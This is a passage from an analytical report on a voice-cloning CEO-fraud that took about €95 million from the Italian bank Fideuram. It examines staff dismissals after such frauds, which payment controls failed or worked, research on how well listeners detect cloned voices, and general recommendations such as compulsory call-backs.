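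The size of the loss explains these departures less well than one might expect. The fraud at FACC cost €41.9 million, not much more than the money missing from Fideuram, which several newspapers put at €36 million and the seizure decree at €39.5 million. That was a serious loss for FACC, a manufacturer, while Fideuram's made little difference to Intesa's profits. Fideuram therefore had much less financial reason to dismiss anyone, yet its chairman left fifteen days after the last transfer, officially for personal reasons. Peebles dismissed an employee over a sum that would have been negligible for FACC.

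Judging a person by the unrecovered loss is also somewhat arbitrary. The Milan manager authorised nearly €24 million, and if almost all of it was recovered, her bank may have forgiven her. But she had no control over whether the money was still in Barcelona when investigators got there. If the fraudsters had emptied the account a day earlier, her decision would have been just as careless, but the bank would have lost far more.

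It would be fairer to judge people by whether they followed a written rule, but the known cases offer little evidence on how often this decides the outcome. FACC's supervisory board accused Stephan of violating his duties, a broader charge than breaking a payment rule. In the Peebles case, the lack of training helped the employee, which suggests that a company with clear instructions would have a stronger case against someone who ignored them. Fideuram's internal payment rules are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether Molesini or the head of finance broke one.

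Publicity can't have directly caused most of these departures. FACC announced its fraud before it dismissed anyone, but Pathé dismissed its executives months before the court's judgment made the details widely known, and Molesini resigned more than six months before *Corriere della Sera* told the story. The fear of publicity may still have influenced all three companies, because an owner who expects a fraud to become public has a reason to replace the company's leaders first.

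The comparison is also limited to cases that became public. Much of what is known about Pathé comes from the judgment in a lawsuit the finance chief brought over his dismissal. If Pathé had kept him, there would have been no judgment, and the same is true of Peebles.

Dismissals could look much more common than they are if the frauds that lead to them are more likely to become public. Suppose 100 companies suffer such a fraud and 20 of them dismiss the person who was deceived. If half of those 20 cases become public, but only a tenth of the other 80, there will be 18 public cases, and 10 of them will involve a dismissal. An outsider counting only public cases would put the dismissal rate at 56%, when it was 20%. The error can also run the other way, since a company can arrange a quiet resignation that nobody connects with a fraud. Molesini's resignation would have gone unconnected too if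 the newspaper hadn't published its report in September.

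## Which payment controls failed, which worked, and what has changed?

No control at Fideuram stopped any of the eleven transfers before it left the bank. A call to the supposed sender, on a number already on file, would probably have exposed the fraud, but apparently nobody made one. A second person's involvement gave little protection because the fraudsters had deceived him too. The Portuguese bank BPI probably raised the alarm on the third day, and Fideuram's own checks then confirmed the fraud. Neither Fideuram nor its parent, Intesa, has since announced a change to its payment controls.

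Without access to Fideuram's internal payment rules, it is often unclear whether the bank lacked a control or someone bypassed it. A bank can add a missing rule in a day, but rewording a rule will not be enough if staff ignore it when the chairman is in a hurry.

### Who could order a payment, and how much?

A bank normally keeps a list of who may order payments and up to what amount. For example, a treasury manager might release up to €5 million alone but need a second signature for anything larger. The person who decides on a payment should not also send it. Circular 285, the Bank of Italy's main rulebook for banks, requires them to separate operational work from checks on that work.

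It is not public whether Fideuram's chairman, Paolo Molesini, was on such a list. If he wasn't, anyone who checked the list had a reason to refuse his request even without suspecting fraud.

The amounts are weak evidence of what the limits were. The first transfer was for €4.98 million, just under €5 million, which would be a natural limit to set, though this may be a coincidence. If there was such a limit, it did not block larger transfers the next day, when six transfers averaged €7.9 million.

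On Wednesday 25 February Fideuram made four payments totalling €42.565 million to a single account of a Hong Kong company. A buyer who owed that much would more naturally send it in one payment. Splitting it makes sense if a limit applied to each payment but not to their total. Such a limit would have been at least €10.6 million, the average of the four, because at least one payment must have been that large. The fraudsters would then have known the limit or guessed it well. But the split may instead have been part of their story, with each payment presented as an instalment. A limit on the daily total for each payee would deal with both possibilities.

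### Why did a second person not help?

Dual authorisation requires two people to approve a payment before the bank sends it. Usually one employee enters the payment and another releases it. This protects a bank well against typing errors and against a dishonest employee acting alone, but much less well against a false story that both people believe.

The reports do not establish how many people had to approve Fideuram's transfers. They describe only two men, the chairman and the head of finance. Williams reports that someone posing as the chief executive had told the head of finance to expect the chairman's request. If so, both men relied on the same fraudsters.

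A calculation with illustrative figures, not Fideuram's, shows why this matters. Suppose a checker misses one fraudulent request in ten. A second checker who is equally good and uses independent information also misses one in ten of the frauds that got past the first, so together they miss one in a hundred (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01).

If the second checker relies on the same false source as the first, whatever deceived the first will nearly always deceive the second. For example, if the second misses 95% of the frauds that got past the first, the two together miss 9.5% of all frauds (0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095), hardly better than the 10% that one checker would miss alone.

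| Illustrative arrangement | Frauds missed per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| One checker | 100 |
| Two checkers with independent information | 10 |
| Two checkers relying on the same false source | 95 |
| Three checkers relying on the same false source | About 90 |
| Two checkers relying on the same false source, and a third with independent information | About 10 |

A third signature adds almost no protection if the third person reads the same forged documents. Having one person phone the real chief executive cuts losses to about a tenth, even if the other two checkers catch nothing.

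In the table's example, the second checker still catches a few frauds. Fideuram's position may have been worse, because the second man had a message that seemed to confirm the chairman's request and may have made him more confident than the request alone would have. Rank could also have made checks less effective further down. If a treasury employee had to release payments that the head of finance had entered, he would have been checking his own boss, who appeared to be acting for the chairman.

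### The call that nobody made

A call-back means checking an instruction by ringing the supposed sender on a number already on file. Molesini did speak to someone who sounded like the lawyer, but this was not a call-back because the caller had rung him. An incoming call is poor evidence of identity, even when the right name appears on the screen, because fraudsters can falsify the displayed number.

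Molesini or the head of finance could have phoned the real Carlo Messina, or phoned the law firm's switchboard and asked for the lawyer. None of the reports mentions either call, and it is unknown whether Fideuram's rules required one.

Private banks commonly phone clients before acting on emailed transfer requests, because criminals often break into clients' email accounts. A request from the bank's own chairman doesn't appear to carry that risk. If Fideuram required these calls only for clients' transfers, and not for transfers of its own money, its staff might have checked a client's request to transfer €50,000 more carefully than the chairman's request to transfer €95 million.

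Call-backs can also fail if a fraudster has persuaded someone to change the number on file or has taken over the real person's telephone number. Embarrassment is probably the more common obstacle, since few people want to ring the head of the group to check that a request really came from him. A compulsory rule removes much of that awkwardness, because the employee is following a procedure rather than expressing personal doubt.

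A question that only the real person can answer is a useful substitute when a call-back is impossible. In 2024, a Ferrari executive speaking to a false chief executive noticed odd tones in the voice and grew suspicious. He asked which book the real chief executive had recommended to him a few days earlier, and the caller hung up, Bloomberg reported.

### Can people recognise a cloned voice?

Recent experiments suggest that listeners are poor at telling cloned voices from real ones. Lavan and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, played people 80 voices, half human and half AI-generated, and asked which were which. Some of the AI voices were clones of particular people, while others imitated nobody. Listeners judged 58% of the clones to be human, compared with 62% of the real human voices.

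If half the voices had been clones and half human, those listeners would have been right about 52% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. They did better with AI voices that didn't imitate a real person, mistaking 41% of them for human.

*People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) tested something closer to what Molesini had to do. Listeners heard pairs of recordings and judged whether both came from the same speaker. When one was a real voice and the other its clone, they said it was the same person about 80% of the time. In a separate task, they recognized an AI voice as artificial only about 60% of the time.

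The listeners in these experiments heard short recordings of strangers, whereas Molesini knew the lawyer and spoke with the caller. Familiarity might have helped him notice a wrong word or an unusual rhythm. But the listeners knew that some of the voices were artificial, and he had no such warning. He was also expecting a call about the deal, and he was listening on a telephone, which can hide flaws in a voice. The software has improved since researchers made these recordings, so the results may overstate how well people would detect cloned voices now.

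Payment approvers should give almost no weight to a familiar voice. If an approver thinks a call is equally likely to be genuine or cloned, hearing a voice that sounds human should raise his confidence that it is genuine from 50% to about 52% (0.62 ÷ (0.62 + 0.58)), based on the figures from Lavan and colleagues. That increase is too small to justify releasing €5 million. Training staff to listen for robotic pauses may even do harm if it makes them trust a clone that has none.

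Call-backs can still help, because when an employee rings a number on file, the number is the evidence of identity and the voice hardly matters.

### Were the payees plausible?

Before paying a company for the first time, a careful bank looks it up in the public register, finds out who owns it and what it does, and confirms the account details through a separate contact. A treasury has fewer new payees than most departments because it mostly pays other banks, clearing houses and similar institutions whose account details it already holds. Payments to several unfamiliar companies in three days should therefore have stood out.

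The payees were also a poor fit for the story of a bank acquisition. A buyer normally pays the sellers, or pays into an account that a bank or lawyer holds until the deal closes. Here the money went to several Portuguese companies and then to one in Hong Kong. The forged papers may have included an explanation, but an employee who knew nothing about voice cloning could have asked why buying one bank required paying so many companies.

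None of the reports shows whether Fideuram's staff looked up these companies, or what they would have found. A ten-minute search could have saved millions of euros if it had shown that Vertentarticulada, the Portuguese company that received the first transfer, was only a few months old and had no obvious business, but finding years of filed accounts might have reassured the staff.

### What does the EU's name check do?

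Since 9 October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to offer customers a check that the payee's name matches the account number. The customer enters both, and the sending bank passes them to the receiving bank, which compares the name with its records. Within seconds, the customer sees whether the name matches, nearly matches or doesn't match, and can still send the money after a warning.

The rule took effect more than four months before the fraud, but it may not have applied to any of the eleven transfers. The check didn't cover the last four, which went to Hong Kong, outside the EU. It did cover ordinary euro transfers to Portugal, which is in the euro area, but the regulation exempts payments sent through systems built for large and urgent transfers, such as T2, which the euro area's central banks run. A bank's treasury might well use T2 to send several million euros urgently. It isn't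 clear from the published accounts how Fideuram sent the money.

Even if the check ran, it probably found nothing wrong. Il Giornale reports that the forged emails listed the companies as well as their accounts. If an account really belonged to Vertentarticulada and Fideuram's staff entered that name, the check would have correctly returned a match, which might have reassured someone who was starting to have doubts.

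The check works better against fake supplier invoices that carry the criminals' own account number, because the supplier's name then doesn't match the account. But fraudsters who invent a deal can also invent a reason to pay any company they control. The check still forces them to give the account holder's real name, which helps if somebody then asks who that company is.

Criminals can also pass a name check by opening an account under a false identity. Italy's financial intelligence unit warned on 8 June 2026 that criminals were opening and using accounts in the names of invented people, or of real people who knew nothing about it (UIF, 2026). It also described the criminal use of generative AI and the growing spread of realistic deepfakes. If a receiving bank accepts such an identity when it opens the account, it will later confirm the name to anyone who checks. No published evidence shows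 that this happened with the companies in the Fideuram case.

### Holding unusual payments

A hold delays a payment whose size, destination or payee looks unusual. Banks use software to find such payments among customers' transfers. It is unknown whether Fideuram used similar software on its own treasury's payments, or whether any of the eleven transfers triggered a warning that someone dismissed.

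A bank's treasury regularly moves tens of millions of euros, so a warning based only on the amount would go off too often. The fraud had a much rarer combination of features: a new payee, a foreign company that was not a bank, a demand for secrecy and a request that began on a chairman's telephone.

The fraudsters' story was also familiar. Il Giornale places the case in a series of frauds against large Italian companies, including the betting company Sisal, which lost €5.5 million, and the engineering group Maire Tecnimont, which lost 18 million. The Maire Tecnimont fraud closely resembled this one. According to the Economic Times of India in January 2019, fraudsters posing as the group's chief executive and a Swiss lawyer told the head of its Indian subsidiary about a secret acquisition in China. They said the group couldn't send the money from Italy because of regulatory problems. The subsidiary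 sent it to Hong Kong in three payments within a week.

Seven years later, Fideuram's chairman heard much the same story, including the claim that the parent company couldn't pay for its own deal. A bank could have made that combination of details an automatic reason to stop a payment, without needing to detect AI.

Holding every payment for 48 hours without checking anything would not have been enough, though. BPI would not have received the money, so it would have had nothing to report, and the same transfers might have left two days later. Holding only the later payments could have worked better. If Fideuram had sent Monday's €4.98 million and held the rest until Thursday, BPI's warning on Wednesday could have limited the loss to the first transfer, provided it was enough to make BPI suspicious.

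Fideuram had no legal deadline that prevented it from asking questions before it sent the money, and the only deadline came from the fraudsters. EU law generally requires a bank to deliver a customer's euro transfer by the end of the next working day, which leaves little time for questions, but Fideuram was moving its own money.

### Who raised the alarm?

Reuters reports that Fideuram itself soon noticed something wrong with the payments, then warned the authorities and other banks in several countries. Il Giornale also reports that Fideuram's internal controls raised the alarm. But according to Williams's summary of the seizure decree, BPI reported the suspicious payments to Fideuram on 25 February, and internal checks then exposed the fraud.

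These accounts are compatible if BPI's warning prompted the internal checks, which is the most likely sequence. Williams names the bank, gives a date and attributes the account to a court document, whereas Reuters and il Giornale don't explain why Fideuram ran the checks. People close to a bank would also be more likely to mention its own checks than another bank's warning, although Reuters does not identify its sources. This conclusion is weaker because it depends on one second-hand summary of the decree.

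BPI was well placed to notice that the payments were suspicious. Fideuram's staff could see only that they were making the payments they intended, but a receiving bank knows when a company opened its account, what business it declared and how much money usually passes through. Banks have to monitor accounts for money laundering, and a standard sign of it is millions of euros arriving in an account with little activity and immediately moving on.

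The warning still came too late for three quarters of the money sent to Portugal. Il Giornale reports that the Milan prosecutors worked with magistrates in Lisbon through Eurojust to secure the rest. Il Giornale and Il Post both report that the bank that received the Hong Kong transfers sent that money back.

The most revealing missing fact is what time BPI's warning arrived. Fideuram sent the four Hong Kong transfers on the same day. If it sent them in the morning and heard from BPI in the afternoon, the warning came just in time to recall them. If BPI wrote first, Fideuram sent €42.565 million after another bank had called the earlier transfers suspicious. That would suggest a serious failure to pass the warning to the people making payments, even though the money came back.

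### What has changed in the rules?

The EU is tightening its rules on payment fraud, but mostly to protect customers. In November 2025 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on a new Payment Services Regulation. It requires banks to refund customers tricked by a fraudster posing as their bank, and payment companies to share information about suspected fraud. It did not yet apply in February 2026.

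The refund rule would not have helped Fideuram, because the bank was spending its own money and the fraudsters posed as an executive and a lawyer. Sharing information between banks is more promising. If another bank had already linked one of the Portuguese companies to a fraud, an alert might have reached Fideuram before the second day's transfers. But fraudsters could avoid such alerts by using new companies, which they can afford if they expect to steal €95 million.

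The June 2026 communication from UIF, the independent unit within the Bank of Italy that collects reports of suspicious transactions, is relevant mainly to banks that receive stolen money. Its description of false identities gives banks a reason to check more carefully who is opening an account. It does not cover how a treasury should check an order from its own chairman, which was the weak point at Fideuram. The older duty in Circular 285 to separate tasks is more relevant to that weakness, but each bank decides the details.

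### What would make a similar fraud harder?

These are general recommendations, and there is no evidence that Fideuram has adopted any of them. The most useful would be a compulsory call-back for every large first payment to a payee. Someone who has not dealt with the requester should make the call, using a number that did not come from the requester. The rule should have no exceptions for rank or secrecy, because a fraudster will ask for them.

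Secrecy is the hardest part, because some acquisitions really are secret. But EU market abuse rules require listed companies to keep a list of everyone with access to inside information, and the people on it must acknowledge their duties in writing. A real acquisition large enough to matter to Intesa's investors would have such a list, so a treasury manager could ask the group's compliance office whether the project exists and whether he is on the list, without revealing anything to outsiders. The fake lawyer's confidentiality agreement imitated this paperwork, but signing it would not have added anyone to the real list.

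The group could also give each confidential deal a code name and tell the treasury through a fixed internal channel which payments to expect. An order that arrived by WhatsApp would then not match any expected payment. This would make genuine deals less convenient, but a subsidiary's treasury rarely has to pay for an acquisition by its parent.

### What has Fideuram changed?

Williams writes that Fideuram and Intesa "immediately activated protective measures" when they discovered the scam. Williams then gives the partial recovery of the money as the result, so the phrase almost certainly refers to recalling and freezing payments. The phrase is not evidence of new limits, approvals or call-backs.

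The only other possible sign of change is the half-year report's remark about growing fraud risks, which Zazoom quotes. The remark doesn't mention any response to those risks, and many banks could have written it in 2026.

Fideuram may well have tightened its controls privately, since it would be surprising for a bank to lose this much money and leave its procedures unchanged. It also has a good reason to withhold the details, because a fraudster who knows the limits can plan around them. But the bank could disclose that it now requires an independent call-back without revealing who makes the call or what payment amount triggers it. The next natural place for such a statement is the 2026 annual reports, which Fideuram and Intesa should publish in spring 2027, because banks use these reports to describe how they manage operational risk.
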